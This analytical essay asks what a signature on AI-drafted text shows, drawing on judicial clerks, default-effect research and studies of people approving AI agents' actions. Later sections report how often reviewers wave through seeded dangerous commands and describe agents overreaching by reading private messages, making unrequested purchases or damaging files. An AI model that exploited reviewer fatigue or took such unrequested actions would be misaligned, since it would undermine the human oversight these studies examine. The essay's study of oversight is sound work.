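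The moderators conceded that Nanda's posts would pass. One of them thought the four he had linked looked fine, and the site's detection software gave them a score of zero. Both checks concern how a post reads, and a post can sound like Nanda while making a claim he doesn't hold. A better test, proposed in another reply, is whether the author would still endorse each claim if a reader asked about it.

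Nanda will probably pass that test because he has said most of the post aloud before the AI writes anything. When he edits, he compares the text with a view he already has. The footbridge engineer can do the same with a sentence about the bearing they pushed, but perhaps not with one about a girder they photographed without looking closely.

### Judges and the clerks who draft for them

People signed other people's drafts long before LLMs. Officials draft ministers' letters, and junior doctors write notes that senior doctors countersign. In the US federal courts of appeals, a judge usually has four law clerks, many of them recent graduates who stay for a year. *The Management of Staff by Federal Court of Appeals Judges* (Gulati and Posner, 2016) draws on interviews with 75 judges and describes a standard model in which a clerk drafts the opinion and the judge edits it. *How Should a Judge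 Be* (Lat, 2016) defends the practice and cites a study in which 95% of the federal judges surveyed assigned drafting to clerks.

The judges Lat quotes do far more than delete. Kermit Lipez decides the case after preparing for the hearing and listening to the argument, gives the clerk directions for the draft, and spends many hours rewriting it. He has "no reservations" about calling the result his opinion. Beverly Martin sits down with the clerk who wrote the draft and asks questions, and if she doesn't understand something, the clerk teaches her until she does. Lat admits that judges who rubber-stamp drafts are less likely to describe their methods.

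Diane Sykes estimates that she often ends up writing 60 to 75% of a published opinion herself, but she edits routine rulings only lightly. Lat imagines an easy appeal in which the judge reads a three-page draft, has no changes and issues it. He sees nothing wrong with that if the ruling is correct. A judge who would have changed a bad draft can endorse a good one by leaving it alone. But Lat assumes the ruling is correct, while the town official needs the signature as evidence of correctness.

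Richard Posner, who wrote his own opinions as a judge, objected that whoever writes the first draft controls the final product more than the editor realizes. In his example, a clerk drafting an opinion discovers a problem that nobody noticed before the judges voted. The clerk may hide it, to avoid admitting that their earlier advice was poor and because they think their job is to defend the outcome the judge chose. The judge then finds nothing to delete, because the fault lies in what the draft leaves out. A bridge report that doesn't mention a loose handrail has the same fault. An engineer can't fix it by deleting text, and an opt-in draft doesn't solve the problem either.

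In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a trial judge's decision that five defendants were liable for a child's brain damage. According to Double Aspect's *What They Said* (2013), the judge had taken 321 of the 368 paragraphs of reasons from one side's submissions. The Court disapproved of the practice but didn't set the decision aside for it. Under its ruling, copied reasons stand unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not put their mind to the issues.

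This reverses the presumption in *Planet49*, where the European judges refused to infer consent from a box that a user had left ticked. Unlike that user, the trial judge had a duty to decide and had heard the evidence before copying anything. Even so, the Supreme Court presumed only that the judge had considered the case. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reports that the Court went on to clear four of the five defendants.

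### What carries over to an AI draft

A judge chooses a clerk, works with them for a year and learns what they tend to get wrong. An engineer can learn an AI system's usual errors in a similar way, and a system with thousands of users builds up a longer record than any clerk, although an update may change which errors it makes. But the signer may not know that an AI system was involved. Judge Julien Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion, without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers then released an early draft that had not been through the usual review.

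Supervisors can also check a sample of a drafter's work closely and read the rest more lightly, and this method carries over well to AI. An engineering firm could pick signed reports at random, check every sentence against the bridge, and pool the results from all engineers who use the same system. The results would show how far to trust the signed reports in general, but not whether this engineer considered the sentence about the bearing.

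Liability carries over to AI-drafted text only in part. The signer still answers for the text, as Senator Charles Grassley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, because a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and judges issue orders in their own names. But a clerk also has a job and a reputation to lose. Judge Henry Wingate (2025), whose clerk had used an AI tool to help draft an order that also went out unreviewed, wrote that he had dealt with the clerk's conduct. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and has staff attach printed copies of all cited cases. An engineer working alone with an AI system is the only person with a reason to be careful.

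Judge Martin's method depends on being able to question the drafter. An AI system can also answer questions, and it can identify the photograph or note a sentence is based on, so the engineer can check that source. Its explanation may not be the real reason the sentence is there, but a clerk who is hiding a problem won't give the real reason either. The larger difference is that Martin routinely asks questions, while an engineer who only deletes may never ask the AI system any.

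Few federal judges use AI to draft documents as a clerk would. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30% of judges had used AI for legal research, but only 1.8% to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents. The low drafting figure may reflect caution about a new tool more than any settled view of what a signature means.

### What opt-in rules cost

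*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, by TsviBT, argues that people who publish surprising AI text without investigating its claims thoroughly don't know enough to publish them, and that those who have investigated could write something better themselves. Judges who rely on clerks would answer that they don't have the time. Martin notes that each active judge on her court took part in an average of 723 decisions on the merits in one year, or about two every day of the year. Lipez thinks that he could manage without clerks but that his opinions would be much shorter and less grounded in the law and the record.

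Someone who holds the deletion view can argue against opt-in rules in a similar way. They can accept that the selective opt-in engineer in the footbridge example has the better approval ratio and still prefer the careful opt-out engineer's report, because it contains 25 more true findings.

They can also object that not everyone will stay selective. Choosing among 100 sentences at ten seconds each takes about 17 minutes, and some engineers will click "add all" instead. Let *a* be the share of engineers who do this. The official can't tell which kind of engineer signed, so the ratio has to combine the approval rates of both kinds from the earlier example:

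approval ratio = [0.70(1 − *a*) + 0.98*a*] ÷ [0.20(1 − *a*) + 0.95*a*]

| | True sentences in the report (of 90) | False sentences in the report (of 10) | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, careful | 88.2 | 6 | 1.63 |
| Opt-in, nobody clicks "add all" | 63 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Opt-in, 20% click "add all" | 68.0 | 3.5 | 2.16 |
| Opt-in, 40% click "add all" | 73.1 | 5 | 1.62 |
| Opt-in, 60% click "add all" | 78.1 | 6.5 | 1.34 |

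Once two in five engineers click "add all", approval of an opt-in report is no better as evidence than approval of a carefully reviewed opt-out draft, and the average opt-in report has 15 fewer true sentences. Once three in five do so, the opt-in reports contain fewer true sentences and more false ones.

These rates are invented, and the comparison assumes that every opt-out engineer is careful. If some of them sign without reading, the opt-out ratio also falls. Software can also omit the "add all" button, or record who used it so that the official can discount those reports. Some of the 27 true sentences that the selective engineer left out may have been padding.

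Still, people try to get around rules they find too burdensome. Nanda wrote that if he had been required to label his posts, he would have broken the rule or published on a personal blog. Others choose to work opt-in. One commenter in the same thread asks an LLM for suggestions on anything important and makes the changes by hand, never pasting its text. But this person starts from their own draft, so they lose much less by leaving out a suggestion than an engineer who starts with an empty report.

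### Reading, recognizing and deleting

The deletion view assumes that the signer reads everything, can recognize faults and finds deletion cheap.

Timestamps can refute the assumption that the person read the draft. Lat's *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks* reports that six former clerks of one federal judge spoke to a committee about her supervision. They said she rarely if ever made substantive edits to their civil orders, and had several times told a clerk to file an order only a few minutes after she received it. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word bridge report takes eight minutes to read, so a signature after two minutes would show that the engineer hadn't read it all. A signature after an hour would show very little, since the engineer may have spent the time on something else. A better test would be to insert an error that no reader could miss, such as a paragraph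 about a bridge in another town.

Testing whether signers recognize faults requires planting subtler errors in sentences they have demonstrably read. Results will probably vary with the kind of sentence. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, lets them write documentation for his software but deletes lines such as a claim that a feature is meant to make the code easier to maintain. He can tell that the LLM made up the reason because the project is his. An engineer has no such advantage with a sentence about a load calculation. Even Willison doesn't rely on deletion for text that expresses opinions or uses "I", which he writes himself.

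Seeded errors can't reveal omissions. To find omissions, researchers could have engineers carry out the same inspection, with some writing reports from scratch and others editing AI drafts, and compare which defects each group mentions. If the editors more often left out defects they had seen, deleting would not be equivalent to writing. The AI-drafted reports could also turn out to be more complete, because an AI system may mention a defect visible in a photograph that a tired engineer would have forgotten.

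Deleting text from an AI draft is easier in one respect than deleting a junior colleague's, since nobody has to be told that their paragraph was bad. Replacing the deleted text takes more work. An experiment could place the same false sentence in two bridge reports, one where the engineer can simply cut it and another where the report needs a correct sentence in its place. If engineers kept the false sentence more often when replacing it required another trip to the bridge, its presence in a signed report would partly reflect the effort of making that trip.

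## The view that attention matters more than the default

On a third view, the default matters much less than whether the reviewer pays attention. Someone who clicks "approve" on a sentence without reading it tells the official no more than someone who scrolls past it, so moving from opt-out to opt-in changes little unless the reviewer also has the time, skill and reason to look. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for something close to this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point out that people are told in guidelines and product messages to audit, review and double-check AI work, but the tools give them almost no means to do it well.

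In the earlier example of a half-read bridge report, the opt-in engineer never added a sentence they hadn't judged. Suppose instead that they judge a share *r* of the sentences and approve a share *c* of the others by reflex:

approval ratio = [0.96*r* + *c*(1 − *r*)] ÷ [0.20*r* + *c*(1 − *r*)]

For an engineer who judges half the sentences, the ratio is 4.8 if *c* is 0, as in the earlier opt-in case, and 1.63 if *c* is 1, as in the opt-out case. A modest amount of reflexive clicking causes much of the drop, since a *c* of 0.25 lowers the ratio to 2.7. So the third view depends on how often people approve things they haven't judged. Some of the best evidence comes from programmers, whose AI tools may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

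### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally stopped before such actions and showed a permission prompt. The agent waits until the user allows or denies the action, so the prompt is a forced choice.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many things in a row stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands through automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with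 the prompts switched off.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly that many. To find out what people let through, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a specially built test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it ran nothing harmful.)

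Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the engineer had to make a choice about each sentence of the bridge report, she or he would face well over 50 prompts.

Anthropic also gave the commands to an AI classifier that blocks actions it rates as risky. It blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, and did no worse in long sessions. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6%.

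### Estimating the ratio

Users approve 97% of prompts, and testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, a ratio of about 1.12. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous before review, about one in 1,120 approved commands would be dangerous.

This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups. The 97% comes from users working on their own projects and covers all prompts, not just safe ones. The 86.4% comes from testers in an artificial environment, and Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary prompts those testers approved.

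Still, the testers' ratio was at most 1 ÷ 0.864, or 1.16, because nobody can approve more than 100% of safe commands. By the same reasoning, it was at most about 1.20 early in a session and 1.05 after 50 prompts. These limits don't apply to Claude Code's real users, who may catch more dangerous commands. They would have to stop just over half of them to reach a ratio of 2.

### How much weight the test can bear

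Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with the automated check as the default, so it had a reason to want human review to look poor. The testers also had little reason to be careful. Wiping a test environment destroys nothing the tester cares about, while a developer could lose a week's work. The developer also knows the project and may recognize a command that does not belong in it.

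The drop from 17% to 5% also calls for some caution. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The result is more worrying because the commands were clearly dangerous, and reviewers who miss those will probably miss subtle faults more often.

Anthropic reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose between the two, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

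Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation requests don't make people behave safely, but noted that the check would have let 11% of the harmful commands through. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice would make no sense if human review were worthless, and the company is comparing the check with a typical user clicking through prompts.

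An independent experiment found much better human judgment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who didn't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading their private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others, a ratio of about 2.3.

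One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed, perhaps because they liked the idea. Excluding that call, the ratio is 2.9. These participants also had nothing real at stake, so an artificial setting alone doesn't explain the poor result in Anthropic's test. But they answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and an unrequested purchase is a different kind of fault from a destructive command. The two experiments suggest that an explicit approval can be informative or nearly meaningless, depending on what people have to approve and how often.

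### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands.

There are good reasons to expect that. Plans come up less often, so the user is less likely to have already answered dozens of questions when one appears. More depends on each plan, since a bad one can waste the whole session. Plans are also closer to what the user knows. Someone who asked for a faster search page can tell that a proposal to rebuild the database is excessive, even if they can't read the command that would do it.

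A plan also usually tells the user more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative things that agents show for approval, while most prompts in products show a single line of raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Even a careful person can't judge a command that just starts a script if the harmful part is inside the script.

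The 39% figure doesn't favor any one of these explanations, or even show that people judge plans well. Plans may simply be wrong more often than commands. A user can also reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way. Suppose 41% of plans are bad, and users reject 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. They would reject 39% overall, with an approval ratio of 4.5. Users who rejected 39% of plans at random would have a ratio of 1. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to seed plans with errors, as Anthropic did with commands.

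Still, the figures have helped prompt a proposal to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. For the footbridge, the engineer might approve a dozen findings, such as "the north bearing is seized", before the AI system writes any sentences. The engineer can compare each finding with what they saw on the bridge.

Approving more at once helps people notice some faults but makes others harder to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that a series of harmless-looking approvals can add up to something the user had ruled out, which is a reason to show people the whole series. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in its details. The engineer who approved "crack in the main girder" would not have approved the wrong crack length that the AI system later wrote into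 the text.

### Time, skill and a reason to look

A survey of 203 developers gives little support for the idea that people pay more attention to what they approve when the stakes are higher. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked how often developers approve agents' actions without close review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

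These are self-reports, and they don't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and get more prompts, although the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey does show that a person can have a strong reason to look and still not look.

People who are careful in one task are not necessarily careful in another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without examining it. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not reliably higher. An engineer's reputation for careful inspections may therefore be a poor guide to how they treat an AI system's draft.

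In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, when little depended on the result, or when the AI had done well so far. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Attention also does little good unless the person checks the right things. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the available tests didn't reveal. Participants often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Similarly, an engineer can spend an hour correcting the bridge report's grammar and never compare a girder number with the photograph. Better displays may not fix this. *Overseeing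 Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new layout for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

### Which decisions to give to a person

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out where scarce attention does the most good in fact-checking. They paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true, according to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and could look things up before answering. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

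People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI rated it as 50% likely to be true.

To divide the work, Agarwal and colleagues compare two numbers for each AI probability *x*. If the software simply follows the AI, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If a person decides after seeing *x*, they are right with a probability called *V*(*x*), which the researchers estimated from the experiment. The software should decide whenever the first number is larger, and the person should decide otherwise. Grouping the statements into three ranges shows the pattern:

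| Average AI probability that the statement is true | Correct if the software follows the AI | Correct if a person decides after seeing the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The exact boundaries were 33% and 69%. People improved the results within that range and worsened them outside it. When the researchers tested this division with new participants, it got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. It also took less than half as much human time.

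People did worse on the confident cases because they overrated what they had found out for themselves, not because they rubber-stamped the AI's answers. This is a problem for the third view, since they would have scored higher if they had copied the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that curing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while the loss of effort did little harm to the evidence people gathered. People made less effort and worse decisions here, but the lower effort was only a small part of the reason their decisions were worse.

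The August 2026 version of the paper repeats the calculation for a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The share of statements worth giving to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%. The AI alone would get 86.4% of statements right, and people deciding everything with its help would get 83.0%. Dividing the statements between them in the best way would get 86.7% right. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

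For approvals, this suggests asking the person rarely, and where the AI system is unsure. If the same share held for the bridge report, the engineer would judge about 14 sentences out of 100. The signature would cover those 14, and the official would have to trust the other 86 based on the AI system's record. That could be more honest than a signature on all 100, as long as someone tells the official how the sentences were approved.

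It would work only if the AI system's confidence were reliable. A system that is sure about the wrong girder would never ask. The experiment also counted every mistake equally, and its participants were laypeople checking facts from Wikipedia. A bridge report needs some allowance for harm. Ignoring wrong rejections, a question is worth asking when

chance of a fault × chance that the reviewer catches it × harm avoided > cost of asking

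In Anthropic's test, the chance of catching a fault fell from 17% to 5% over long sessions. At the lower rate, the harm has to be 3.4 times as great to justify asking the same question. If fatigue caused that fall, every routine question also makes later, important ones less useful.

### The reply from defenders of opt-in

Defenders of opt-in can point out that Anthropic compared human approval with an automated check and never tested an arrangement in which commands run unless the user stops them. People might have caught even fewer than 13.6% that way. A permission prompt also gives the user a reason to approve, because the agent waits until they answer. With an opt-in draft, an engineer can leave a doubtful sentence in the side panel and carry on with the report.

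Supporters of explicit approval can argue that even a click made without reading records an act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents built by several large companies that pause before consequential actions and resume only after "an explicit, recorded decision". Such a record shows who approved an item and when, so an employer can notice an engineer who approved 40 sentences in a minute. Leaving an unread sentence in an opt-out draft creates no such record. The record helps with assigning responsibility and auditing reviewers, but it doesn't make the click better evidence that the sentence is true.

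Their other answer is to show people fewer prompts. The same document reports Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Large cuts are possible, since Anthropic says in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Fewer prompts may still not be enough. About 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had much time to tire. Yan also tested a version in which software handled eight harmless actions and asked people about the remaining ten. These participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who answered all 18 prompts, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone. Splitting an approval into more clicks doesn't reliably help either, since people have been about as likely to accept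 everything when choosing item by item as when choosing in a batch.

A third group in Yan's experiment could reduce the number of prompts by setting a rule to allow each kind of action, forbid it or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Before the simulated day began, some of them had said that the assistant should never take some of these actions. They approved 24 of the 56 such actions that it asked about.

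## Why people keep what is already there

Anthropic's test of permission prompts had no opt-out group, but researchers studying shopping, health and saving have compared opt-in with opt-out many times. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 results from 73,675 people and found a default effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

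*d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. If people give an average of $10 when they have to opt in to a donation, with a standard deviation of $5, a *d* of 0.68 means they would give an average of $13.40 when they have to opt out. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

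The effect varied a great deal. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear default effect, ten showed none and two showed the opposite. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer choices and a weaker one on environmental choices, and Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold their environmental preferences more firmly. If that's the reason, a default would hardly affect what the footbridge engineer accepts about the bearing they pushed, but it might well affect what they accept about a girder they barely looked at.

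A shift of 27 points would make a signature much weaker evidence that a sentence is true. The selective opt-in engineer approved 70% of true sentences and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 3.5. If having the text already in the report raised both rates by 27 points, they would become 97% and 47%, and the ratio would fall to 2.1. But most default experiments concern preferences, where neither option is false, so they can't show whether the two rates would rise equally.

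### Correcting for unpublished results

Journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect, which inflates the average published effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with a method that looks for an uneven spread of results and fills in studies that seem to be missing. It added eight results with large effects, raising the average to 0.80. They advise caution about their checks because the studies differ so much.

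Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) later got very different results in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed a large, broader collection of experiments on nudges, which are design changes that steer people without taking any option away. They combined many models of how results get selected for publication, giving most weight to those that fit the data best. This adjustment cut the average effect of all nudges from 0.43 to 0.04. For changes to how options are arranged, a group that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure for this group was 0.23. They call the evidence on this group undecided. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, also blame publication bias for inflating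 the averages in the same data.

When people split about evenly on a choice, a *d* of 0.12 is a shift of 6 percentage points and a *d* of 0.23 is a shift of 11. With those smaller shifts, the engineer's ratio would fall only from 3.5 to 2.9 or 2.6.

Neither correction settles the matter for defaults, because both combine defaults with other kinds of nudge. Maier and colleagues also found that effects still varied within the group after the correction, so some defaults may be strong even if the average is small. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts the average of 14 default effects at 0.58, but with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. A default can change what people end up with, but how much it does so depends on why people keep it. Psychologists have three main explanations.

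### Light bulbs with no charge for switching

The explanations are effort, implied recommendation and reference dependence, which means judging the alternatives against what is already in place. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) tested all three in *Partitioning Default Effects* with one imagined scenario. A contractor has just renovated your house and fitted 18 bulbs in the new lights. They are either cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs, at $9 for the set, or efficient compact fluorescents, at $54. The contractor asks whether you are happy with them or would prefer the other kind, and offers to send someone tomorrow to change them at no labor charge.

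In the first experiment, with 190 people, 43.8% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in the sockets, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were. In the second, with 126 people, the figures were 46.5% and 23.6%. The default shifted the choice by more than 20 percentage points in both experiments, even though switching was free and required only a hypothetical second visit from a worker.

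### The work of changing it

Dinner and colleagues distinguish the effort of carrying out a choice from the effort of deciding what one wants. People who decided faster did not keep the default more often, which is some evidence against the idea that people keep it to avoid the effort of deciding. The faster half, who took 23 seconds on average, kept the installed bulbs 57% of the time, and the slower half, who took 64 seconds, kept them 62% of the time, which is not a reliable difference. Time is a rough measure of effort, though, since a person can spend a minute thinking about something else.

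Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how much each explanation applied to each study's design. Their ratings of ease did not predict the size of the default effect. But few of the studies made switching hard, as some real policies do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarized statement. In the nudge-and-sludge analysis, added inconvenience had an average effect of 0.67, though this was based on only five results. Default effects can therefore occur even when switching is easy, but substantial inconvenience probably makes them larger.

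If effort explains why people keep existing text, a false sentence in an AI draft should survive more often when replacing it takes more work and less often when deleting it is easy. A button that rejects a sentence, or a second version to choose from, would make the change easier to carry out, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the crack is on girder three or girder four. To make that decision easier, the software would have to open the right photograph beside the sentence.

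In *Reactive Writers*, people with an AI assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one, because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. Two of the 19 people interviewed read the first few suggestions in full, but once they trusted the assistant, they saved themselves some of that reading by pressing the accept key before reaching the end of the sentence.

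### Reading the draft as advice

People may also keep a default because they think whoever set it recommends it. In experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, found that people who set a default tended to choose the option they favored, and people who saw one took it as a sign of what the person who set it thought they should do. It is therefore often reasonable to read a default as advice.

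The later evidence is divided. Dinner and colleagues asked participants whether they had chosen their bulbs because the contractor seemed to want them to, and the answers didn't predict who kept the default. That result relies on people knowing their own reasons, and a contractor who offers to swap the bulbs for free doesn't seem to have a strong preference. In the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults that coders rated as conveying a recommendation had larger effects. Each additional point on the coders' 0-to-2 scale went with an increase of 0.32 in *d*. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

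An engineer may treat an AI draft as recommended, either because they take it as the AI system's opinion or because they assume their employer would not have bought software that puts unreliable sentences into reports. Good prose strengthens this impression. One writer interviewed for *Reactive Writers* said they had started to believe the suggestions because the text read like the work of someone who had researched the subject. If engineers keep text because it seems recommended, we would expect them to keep more false sentences when they trust the vendor, whether or not the sentences are easy to delete.

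Dinner and colleagues propose countering unintended advice by telling people that the default is not a recommendation. A bridge report, for example, could open with a notice that nobody has checked the text below. People would have to believe the notice, which is hard if the same company advertises the draft as ready to sign.

### Which reasons come to mind first

Dinner and colleagues found most support for reference dependence, which they explain with an account of memory called query theory. A person making a choice asks themselves a series of questions, such as "what is good about the bulbs I have?" and "what would be good about the others?" They ask about the option in place first, and their answers make it harder to recall answers to the next question, so they end up with more reasons for keeping what they have.

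To test this, participants wrote down their thoughts about the choice and labelled each one as for or against a type of bulb. The researchers measured the order of the thoughts as follows:

order = 2 × (median position of thoughts favoring the alternative − median position of thoughts favoring the default) ÷ number of thoughts

A criticism of the alternative counts as favoring the default. If someone lists four thoughts, and the first two favor the default while the last two favor the alternative, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, and the order score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4, or 1. The reverse order gives −1. In the first experiment, people listed more points for the installed bulbs and listed them earlier. The difference was borderline in the second.

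People who already prefer a bulb will naturally think of its advantages first, so the lists alone don't show that order affects choice. The researchers controlled the order in a third experiment with 126 people. Among participants who had to list the case for the installed bulbs first, the default shifted choices by 39 points. Among those who had to start with the case for the alternative, it shifted choices by only 7 points, which could easily be chance. Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminates the effect, but with about 30 people in each group, a remaining effect of 20 points would also fit the data.

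An engineer who reads "the bearing is free to move" in an AI draft would think first of evidence for it, such as how clean the bearing looked. They might remember only later, or not at all, that it didn't shift when pushed. This can happen even to a diligent engineer who reads every word. Recording their own findings before opening the draft might help, as might a question beside each sentence about what would make it false, but a better delete button would not.

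Adding and deleting may also differ in another way. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) note in *Framing the Default* that, in earlier experiments, choosing and rejecting did not always lead to the same result. Someone may favor one of two jobs when asked which to take, yet not reject the other when asked which to turn down. Similarly, an engineer picking sentences for a report may look for merits, while one cutting sentences may look for faults, so they could end up with different reports even if both made a deliberate decision about every sentence.

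### Writers who had already stated their view

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2026) came close to testing two of these remedies on real AI drafts. They gave 1,501 British adults three political proposals each. For every proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote its own version from just one of these. Participants had to edit that version until it reflected their opinion, which made it an opt-out draft.

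Writers changed the AI's version only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. The figure stayed below 30% even when the model was given only a number and generated all the reasons itself. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion, writers chose the AI's over their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better.

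Effort can explain why participants edited the AI text so little, but it can't easily explain why they preferred it to their own paragraph, which was already finished. Stating their view first didn't make them demanding editors. It may still have helped, but the experiment can't tell us because it had no group that saw the AI text before writing anything.

Keeping the text was sensible if it was accurate, and much of it may have been. But to readers who did not know that AI was involved, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme than their own paragraphs did, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. They may have found a shift of that size hard to spot, and they were paid volunteers with little to lose.

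The researchers next tested warnings with another 669 writers, who followed the same procedure. Some had to acknowledge a notice before editing, such as one saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited or which version they preferred. The notices warned about faults but didn't say that the draft wasn't a recommendation, so they weren't quite the remedy that Dinner and colleagues proposed. Still, writers who had taken the draft as advice kept it even after being told to be wary of it.

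Results from a third group of writers are more troubling for anyone who relies on approval, because people approved less often of text that represented them better. For some of these writers, software generated several drafts and picked the one it predicted would be closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases where writers preferred the AI text also fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Röttger and colleagues think the drafts had also lost some of the clarity and confidence that writers liked.

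### From keeping a sentence to believing it

The writers who said that the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better may have been right by the time they said it, because the AI may have changed their opinion. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the experiment that began this line of research, which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) ran with more than 1,500 people. The participants wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant biased towards one side. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely than people who wrote without AI to say afterwards that they held the assistant's opinion.

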